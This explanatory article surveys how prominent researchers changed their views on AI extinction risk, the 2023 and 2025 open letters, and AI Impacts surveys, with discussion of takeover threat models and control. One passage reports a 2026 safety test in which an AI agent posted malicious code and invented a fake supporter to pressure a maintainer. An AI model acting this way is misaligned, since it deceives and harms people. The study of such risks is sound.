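Hinton told CBS News in March 2023 that until recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years off, but that it might now be 20 years or less. In May he predicted 5 to 20 years on Twitter, without much confidence. When CBS asked about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

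Hinton already had doubts about control in 2015. When a journalist asked him whether people could control a superintelligent machine, he answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he thought such a machine was more than half a century away, and he carried on with his research.

Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and the news broke on 1 May. He gave his age, 75, as part of the reason. He also wanted to talk about the dangers without having to think about his employer, although he did not accuse Google of wrongdoing. Hinton met Lazarus just as the news came out and said that he had been unable to sleep for months. He compared the new systems to aliens that people had failed to recognize "because they speak very good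 English" (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*).

By late 2026 Hinton was blunter. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In November he told The Guardian that people might turn out to have been better off without AI. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) also reports his warning of a large incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. This warning can be checked by the end of 2027, unlike most of what he has said about the danger.

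The same month, he joined European leaders in Dublin to discuss AI, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reports his view of what would happen if people could not control AI. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026), Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News writes that he saw "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, though he thought people could still do a lot to prevent it. He believed that AI was close to being able to develop its own successors without human help, and he wanted to slow development down. He was glad that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument that it should continue because China might otherwise get there first.

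### Bengio's account of looking away

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has explained his change of mind in more detail than anyone else. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023, he writes that he began his career in 1986 and that for a long time his goal was purely scientific, to find the simple principles behind intelligence. As companies took over the field, he became interested in its social effects and helped write the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, but his concerns then were problems like discrimination and autonomous weapons.

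In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of machines more intelligent than people. He understood the argument but went on much as before. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He was confident that society would gain a great deal from AI before it became dangerous. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance.

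When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. It could be incoherent, which suggested that it was still poor at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought neural networks most lacked. But within a month or two he was impressed that it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and that it usually at least appeared to reason. In a profile, Time calls his reaction "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

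GPT-4 was better at reasoning, and Bengio thought OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power and data rather than any new principle. He had argued in papers that such systems were missing something important, and had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. If scale was closing part of the gap and his own research might close the rest, he reasoned, human-level AI could not be very far off. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years. This estimate rested partly on his opinion of his own unfinished work, which outsiders had no good way to judge.

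He also worried about misuse, and signed the pause letter that spring partly because he had realized that people could cheaply adapt a harmless chatbot for malicious purposes. A program called AutoGPT also showed how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. Then he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable.

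Bengio gives a psychological explanation for having ignored the risk for so long. He says most people want to believe that their work does good, which gives them the energy to carry on. It hurts to think that they may have contributed to something very destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. He had kept feeling good about his own research by "looking the other way". He told Time that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He also writes that he often thinks of his young grandson. A BBC headline claimed that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies ever saying so.

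This is a plausible account of why a researcher might overlook a real danger, but it cannot show that the danger is real. Someone who has publicly changed their mind also has a self-image to protect. Bengio acknowledges that biases probably still affect his own thinking, and he asks people on both sides to avoid overconfidence.

Bengio does not think uncertainty is a reason to wait. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that people deciding what to do need Szilard's kind of caution, although Fermi's suits a scientist deciding what to assert.

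He went further over the next few years. According to the newsletter Obsolete, in 2024 he thought human-level AI might improve itself until it was in effect a new and more intelligent species, and he feared it could then drive humanity extinct, as humans have done to other species. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI to be safe from the start. In 2026 he chaired the International AI Safety Report, but the report is not a good guide to his own estimate because a chair has to represent other people's opinions.

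### Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, came from outside machine learning and had mocked earlier versions of GPT. He had thought that machines would need hundreds of years to come near the human mind. In a podcast interview in June 2023, he said that part of him now thought it would take 5 years, part thought 20, and part had no idea. He said that watching his core beliefs collapse was traumatic and that he thought about it every day.

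His fear differs from Hinton's. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but he was distressed by the prospect that people would be eclipsed and might come to understand the systems around them as little as cockroaches understand people. Years earlier, a program that composed in the style of Chopin had terrified him when it fooled an audience of music professors, because it seemed to cheapen what he loved most about human beings. He had been expressing similar fears in private since at least 2014.

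Hofstadter remained critical of chatbots. The Decoder (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as reliable authorities on it. This criticism is consistent with his fear, which was about where the technology was going.

### Christiano, who was already worried

Paul Christiano was already concerned about losing control of AI before ChatGPT was released. He was one of the main inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that OpenAI used to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and he led work on aligning language models there. He left in 2021 to concentrate on the theory of alignment and founded the Alignment Research Center, which later tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

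In April 2023 Christiano told the Bankless podcast that there was "maybe" a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). He thought people would deploy AI everywhere until society depended on it, and would be defenceless if the systems then turned on them. He did not expect a sudden attack before that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had already listed him at 10 to 20% on 13 March, the day before GPT-4 came out. Even among people who took the danger seriously, its list ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

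In the podcast Christiano also mentioned something like a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level. He then published a breakdown to clear up the confusion. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the figures:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most people die for some other reason connected with building AI | 9% |
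| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI** | **46%** |

Christiano put the chance that most people would die as a result of a takeover at 11%. He could truthfully give 11%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom), depending on what the interviewer meant by doom. He warned that his answers changed from day to day and said he would not recommend deferring to them.

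In November 2026 he spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks" within 6 to 12 months. He gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether he had become more pessimistic about the outcome or only expected it sooner.

### The objections of LeCun and Mitchell

LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former doctoral student of Hofstadter's.

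LeCun rejected the idea of a sudden disaster. In April 2023 he called it "utterly impossible" that AI would develop dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight, as Bove reports. Engineers would notice problems in weaker systems and fix them, much as they had made aircraft safe. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks making the same point: before any truly belligerent machines there will be "really grumpy" ones, and before those merely annoying ones. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agreed that people would see new risks coming, although he had just signed the extinction statement. (He decided that he should stop signing group statements.)

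This is a good answer to stories in which a machine becomes all-powerful in an afternoon, but not to Christiano, who expected trouble after a long period of growing dependence. Warnings also help only if people act on them. In a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project and invented a supporter to pressure its maintainer. Field reports that Christiano used the case in his lecture. The case fits Brooks's prediction that misbehaving machines would come before catastrophic ones, but by then companies were in a race, and any that stopped to fix the problem risked falling behind.

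LeCun also argued that language models would not lead to human-level AI, because they learn from text, have little grasp of the physical world and cannot plan. He thought human-level AI would need a different design, and that it was too early to make that design safe. Bengio had once believed much the same, but he changed his mind after seeing how far the existing design could go, and because he thought the missing pieces might arrive soon. The claim about planning has since become harder to defend, because the agent in the British test pursued its aim through several steps of deception. LeCun acted on his belief at the end of 2025, when he left Meta to start a company whose models learn how the physical world works.

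LeCun's deepest disagreement with Hinton is about motives. He argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution in social animals, not from intelligence, and that engineers will give AI its objectives and can build in limits. Hinton agreed that AI has no natural drives, but thought it would seek control as a means to other ends. LeCun replies that a well-designed objective would prevent this. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers can reliably give a system the objectives they intend. In 2023 Bengio said that nobody yet knew how to do this, while LeCun expected that engineers would learn.

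Mitchell doubts that a machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity but so obtuse that it follows some instruction to a ruinous extreme, as in the usual picture of a dangerous superintelligence. She argues that real intelligence includes common sense and an understanding of what people mean, and that it can't simply be given an arbitrary goal. The standard reply is that a machine could understand what people want without caring. Hinton said in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". The British test gives this reply some support, because when researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. But the model was not a superintelligence, and the institute had switched off some of its safeguards, so Mitchell's claim about far more capable minds remains untested.

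She also objects that talk of extinction is speculative and distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) replies that even a small probability of so great a loss deserves serious attention. That argument can justify worrying about almost anything unless there is independent reason to think the probability is more than negligible. Bengio believes there is, since many experts think superhuman AI could arrive within years and nobody has shown how to control it. He also writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

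### How much the conversions count as evidence

People usually give more weight to a change of mind when the person loses something by it. Bengio had to question the value of his own career, and Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. Neither had an obvious financial reason to change his mind. But Hinton gave up less than it seemed, because he was 75 and ready to retire, and the warnings made him more famous than ever. LeCun and Christiano also had possible motives for their views. LeCun worked for a company that was giving its models away, though he had held similar opinions for years. Christiano's organization existed to work on a problem that LeCun thought would be solved through ordinary engineering.

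Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter did not change their minds independently. Bengio credited a talk by Hinton for part of his essay's argument, and Hofstadter mentioned having watched an interview with Hinton. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

They are most persuasive on the speed of progress. Hinton and Bengio knew what neural networks could do, and progress was faster than they had estimated in advance. Their forecasts can still be wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still needed radiologists long after the five years were up. Hinton and Bengio had less special knowledge about whether a more intelligent system would turn against people, and they could learn little about that from a chatbot that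 could explain jokes. Expecting such systems sooner made the old argument about this danger urgent, but it didn't make the argument any stronger.

The views of a few eminent scientists also can't be taken as those of their profession. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had much the same experience, reached the opposite conclusion. Journalists also had good reason to report Hinton's resignation, but none to report on the many researchers who tried ChatGPT that winter and didn't change their minds.

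## The two open letters of 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

In the spring of 2023 thousands of people signed public warnings about AI, which made Hinton's and Bengio's fears look widespread. The pause letter of March asked laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. The extinction statement of May was a single sentence that did not call for specific action from anyone. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the extinction statement, and many people signed the pause letter for reasons unrelated to extinction.

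### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology, released the pause letter on 28 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The institute is led by Max Tegmark, the physicist who argued on Bengio's side in the Toronto debate. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose it. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Most AI research and the use of existing models could continue.

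The letter gave several kinds of reasons for a pause. It asked whether to let machines spread propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, and whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" or "risk loss of control of our civilization". It criticized a race to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control. It also quoted OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and added, "That point is now." Someone who cared only about jobs or propaganda could find a reason to sign, as could someone who feared a machine takeover.

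The letter didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training. But OpenAI had kept the details of GPT-4's training secret, so outsiders could only guess where to put the limit.

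### Who signed, and who didn't

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organizations. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed but nobody from OpenAI did. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March. By August 2026 the institute's page showed 31,810.

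Some of the early signatures were fake. People shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of Bill Gates, Yann LeCun, the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Sam Altman, whose own company the letter asked to pause. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that it had removed the fake Altman and Gates signatures and tightened its checks. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. The institute stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

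The fake signatures were embarrassing, but they cast little doubt on the prominent names that remained. Because anyone could sign, the total number of signatures is weak evidence of how many AI researchers supported the letter, and even a researcher's genuine signature could mean many things.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. People without time for a half-hour interview could fill in a form instead.

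A large majority of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Only "a few" shared its focus on existential risk. The others talked about misinformation, unemployment, fraud, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count of those who feared extinction, so we can't calculate a percentage from their study.

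Signatories mostly wanted to make the public and regulators pay attention, or to help developers who would have liked to slow down. Hardly any signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

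James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the pause letter, feared extinction and argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Joe Kwon, who also signed, researched more immediate problems. He would have been content if the letter drew attention to AI's risks and to proposed regulations without stopping anything.

Broader concern about control was much more common than fear of extinction. Nearly all the interviewees worried that developers did not understand their own systems. Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist, said people were building systems too complex to "understand and control". Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, pointed out that a machine may give you exactly what you asked for when you should have asked for something else. Hinton's argument depends on similar premises, but most of these signatories did not draw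 his conclusion, or at least had more pressing worries.

The study was a course paper that had not been peer-reviewed, and its sample was small and self-selected. It covered only early signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, and they may have differed from the tens of thousands who signed later. These weaknesses would seriously undermine an estimate of how many signatories feared extinction, but they matter less for the finding that people signed for very different reasons, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that.

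Murray (2023) interviewed three computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, about the pause letter. Pierre Baldi signed it although he doubted that a worldwide pause was possible. Padhraic Smyth signed because researchers could not characterize what their models were capable of. Sameer Singh did not sign, although he had been studying that problem for years and thought wide use of the models could have catastrophic consequences. He felt the letter neglected the more concrete danger that people would trust systems that only seemed reliable.

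A signature is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes about losing control of AI. It shows that they thought signing was better than not signing. Benjamin Rosman, whom the students also interviewed, said that you never agree with everything in such a document and have to "weigh it up". Not signing is even weaker evidence, as Singh's case shows.

### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, titled *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and many of their senior colleagues. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's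 leaders had not signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, perhaps because of the trouble in March.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short because he feared that a longer text would obscure the main message and that "people might object to small details", according to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. Altman had objected to such details in the pause letter. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he told an audience at MIT in April that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that an early version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5.

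The extinction statement had even less technical nuance, and it did not mention a pause or say who should reduce the risk, or how. The head of a laboratory could sign it, count his own company's safety research as his contribution, and continue training the next model. Meyer thought the lack of detail must have been a big draw for signatories like Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, since the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do.

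The statement was so short that it also hid differences among its signatories. It doesn't mention control, and the center's own list of dangers included AI-designed chemical weapons as well as machines that people could no longer control, so a signatory might have been thinking of terrorists. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time. Barto, who had told the MIT students about propaganda and careless engineering as well as badly specified goals, signed this statement too.

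Hendrycks thought that many people, even in the field, wrongly believed only a handful worried about extinction, and he wanted to correct that impression. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, he calls the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. Tegmark gave a similar reason for the pause letter. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that people had feared being called "Luddite scaremongers" and that he wanted them to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. If they were right, the letters revealed a good deal of existing worry. The signatures are better evidence that worry had become respectable than that it had grown, since some signatories, such as Altman and Shane Legg, had expressed theirs years before ChatGPT.

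### Objections and replies

The pause letter supported its claims about risk partly by citing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper about large language models that Google had objected to in 2020. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written the paper, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", which they thought made software sound responsible for what companies did with it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people AI already affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatized by filtering chatbots' output.

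The institute replied that it cared about present harms too and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive". The letter did call for audits, legal liability and ways to label synthetic media, and Timnit Gebru and her colleagues agreed with some of this. But Gebru made a good case against its main demand when she pointed out on Twitter that a pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 would do nothing about GPT-4. Altman had a similar complaint, although he drew a different conclusion from it. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports him saying that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" whose safety issues the letter had left out.

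At a press conference, Bengio defended the six-month pause as time for governments and other bodies to understand and audit the systems, and warned about the concentration of power. Tegmark said the worst case was that humans would gradually lose control of civilization, but that the current risk was losing it to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". He was using "control" in two senses, since the first loss would be to machines and the second to companies. The second concern brought him closer to the critics, who had also complained about the power of a few companies.

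Critics accused the heads of laboratories of using warnings about AI as advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalls the columnist Brian Merchant's argument that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing. Alex Kantrowitz, another writer, suggested that the companies might be asking for regulation in order to help write it, as social media firms had done. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", calls the extinction statement a "media stunt" that made the technology look more powerful than it was and drew attention away from the harm it was doing. A week earlier, Altman had said OpenAI might leave the European Union over a draft law that would make it disclose copyrighted training data.

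This is a reason to discount the signatures of the executives, who gave up nothing by signing and may have benefited. It doesn't show that they were lying, and it doesn't explain why many people with nothing to sell also signed. Altman had also voiced his fears before OpenAI existed. Musk may have had a different motive for supporting the pause letter. He was a major donor to the institute, and soon afterwards newspapers reported that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT. A pause would have given him time to catch up. He launched the company, xAI, that summer, saying he wanted to help prevent human extinction.

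Both texts drew the complaint that they proposed no enforcement. This was more damaging to the pause letter, because the extinction statement was not meant to be a policy, though Hendrycks hoped it would inspire some. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Sundar Pichai told the Hard Fork podcast that a pause would need governments. Asked why he couldn't just email Google's engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" The letter's organizers partly agreed. They believed that the companies would like to pause but were afraid of one another, and that a joint public promise would relieve the pressure. They had asked for a government moratorium as a fallback, and in April they published a paper recommending policies. But the letter didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to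 a company that broke its promise.

Fortune (2023) reported in July that BCS, a British professional body for computing, considered a pause unrealistic and thought it would play into the hands of "bad actors". The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But it acknowledged that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to put them in place would have given competitors more time.

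### What the laboratories did

No laboratory announced a pause. In May 2023, well within the six months the letter had asked for, Pichai told Google's annual developer conference that the company was still training its next model, Gemini, AIwire (2023) reported. He promised that Gemini would have abilities earlier models lacked.

OpenAI may have met the pause letter's literal demand for part of the six months, since Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". But it had made no verifiable commitment, and it continued to develop and sell products built on GPT-4. Companies without a leading model, such as Amazon, put more money into AI. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun.

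Tegmark said in September that he had never expected an immediate pause. He considered the letter a success because politicians now felt able to ask about the danger and the US Senate had held hearings. This account was convenient once no pause had happened, but it agrees with what the signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec that spring. The letter's influence is harder to assess, because GPT-4 came out two weeks before it and Hinton's resignation became public five weeks after. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*, Tegmark blames the companies' refusal to stop on "a race to the bottom".

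### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published another open statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), on 22 October 2025. It is almost as short as the extinction statement but demands much more than the pause letter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it.

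| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | None given | Until scientists agree it is safe and controllable and the public supports it |
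| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Steve Wozniak | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

The new wording fixed one weakness of the pause letter, which would have let laboratories resume training after an arbitrary six months with nothing solved. A prohibition with conditions would last as long as the problem did. But the statement did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how much public support was enough. It also set the limit at superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, instead of comparing new systems with an existing model. A laboratory might not know that its next system was superintelligent until after training it, which could be too late.

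One of the four questions in the pause letter was about control, but the extinction statement did not mention it. The 2025 text made control a condition for going ahead. People could still sign that text for other reasons, since the accompanying explanation also mentioned unemployment, lost freedoms and national security.

The signatories were more varied than in 2023. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 on the first day, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By August 2026 the total was 134,015, more than four times that of the pause letter. The signatures show how far the issue had spread beyond the field, but not how many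 AI researchers wanted a prohibition.

Futurism noted that Altman, Dario Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman had not signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman had signed only the extinction statement, which, unlike the other texts, would not have required their companies to stop anything. They may be as worried now as they were then, because someone can think superintelligence might kill everyone and still oppose a ban, perhaps expecting that less careful developers would ignore it.

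## Surveys of AI researchers before and after the release

AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, happened to put the same questions to a broad sample of AI researchers before and after the release of ChatGPT, first from June to August 2022 and again in October 2023. These surveys are better evidence of opinion across the field than the views of Hinton and Bengio, who are only two people, or the open letters, whose signatories chose to add their names. Over the fourteen months between the surveys, researchers came to expect very capable AI much sooner, but they did not become more pessimistic about what it would do.

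### How AI Impacts ran its surveys

Katja Grace has led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. Her team lists people who recently published at leading AI venues and emails those whose addresses it can find. In 2022 the list came from two top machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the team invited a random half of the authors because a different survey was using the other addresses. Of the people it contacted, 738 responded, or 17%. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited every author it could find. Grace and colleagues report that 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses did not work and that 2,778 people responded from the other 18,459, a response rate of 15%.

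A survey like this can mislead if people who care more about the subject are more likely to answer, so the invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". The team also tested paying people in 2023, offering 5% of the researchers $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The payment was generous for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and it gave people with no strong views on AI risk a reason to take part.

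Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and often one of several versions of a question. This kept the survey short and let the team test whether wording affected the answers, which it did. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the forecast time to a 50% chance was 17 years with the first version and 34 years with the second, a bigger gap than the change between the two surveys. But the team assigned the versions at random and in equal numbers, so wording does not explain why the combined forecast changed.

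### Earlier dates, similar odds

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three estimates, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average probability reached 50%. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 13-year change came between surveys little more than a year apart.

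The dates themselves are not very reliable. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but respondents put an even chance of that at 2116, 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. That forecast had also moved earlier, from 2164, as had 21 of the 32 narrower forecasts that appeared in both surveys, such as writing a good school history essay. These moved by only about a year on average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could make all the dates too early, though it would not easily explain a sudden shift. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report by Tom Adamczewski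 that offers a better method of analysing these forecasts and code anyone can use to check them.

The survey then asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
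| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median stayed the same, but the answers shifted considerably. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half the respondents give 10% or more, and then it can rise directly to 10%. It was close to that point in 2022 but further from it in 2023, when the mean was more than a third lower. Respondents also gave slightly less probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so they had not simply become more optimistic. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely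 bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

A researcher could reasonably worry more without thinking catastrophe more likely. One who had given catastrophe a 5% chance and expected human-level AI in 2060 might still say 5% in 2023 but expect human-level AI in 2047. She would then have 13 fewer years to prevent a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio also changed their minds mainly about timing, although they drew far more alarming conclusions than most of their colleagues seem to have drawn.

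Support for safety research had grown a lot since 2016, but nearly all of the growth came before ChatGPT. The rise from 68% in 2022 to 70% after the release could easily be due to chance, since only 263 people answered the question in 2022. The survey also defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. Its examples ranged from long-term existential risk to making algorithms easier to interpret, so researchers could support safety research without fearing a loss of control.

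Respondents in 2023 were not very receptive to the pause letter's main idea, either. Asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower one, 39% a faster one and 27% the current one. In the same survey, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, down from 59% in 2022. The warnings from Hinton and Bengio that spring had therefore not done much to change this view.

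### A worked example: the fall from 48% to 38%

Any sample will differ somewhat from the population it comes from. For a percentage, the usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number who answered.

In 2022, 48% of 559 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2023, 38% of 2,704 respondents did. The standard error of this 10-point fall is about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 to 14.5 points. If the shares in the two populations had been equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

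So the difference between the two groups of respondents was almost certainly not due to chance alone. But the calculation assumes that each group was a random sample of researchers, and in both years fewer than a fifth of the people invited responded. It also doesn't show why the groups differed.

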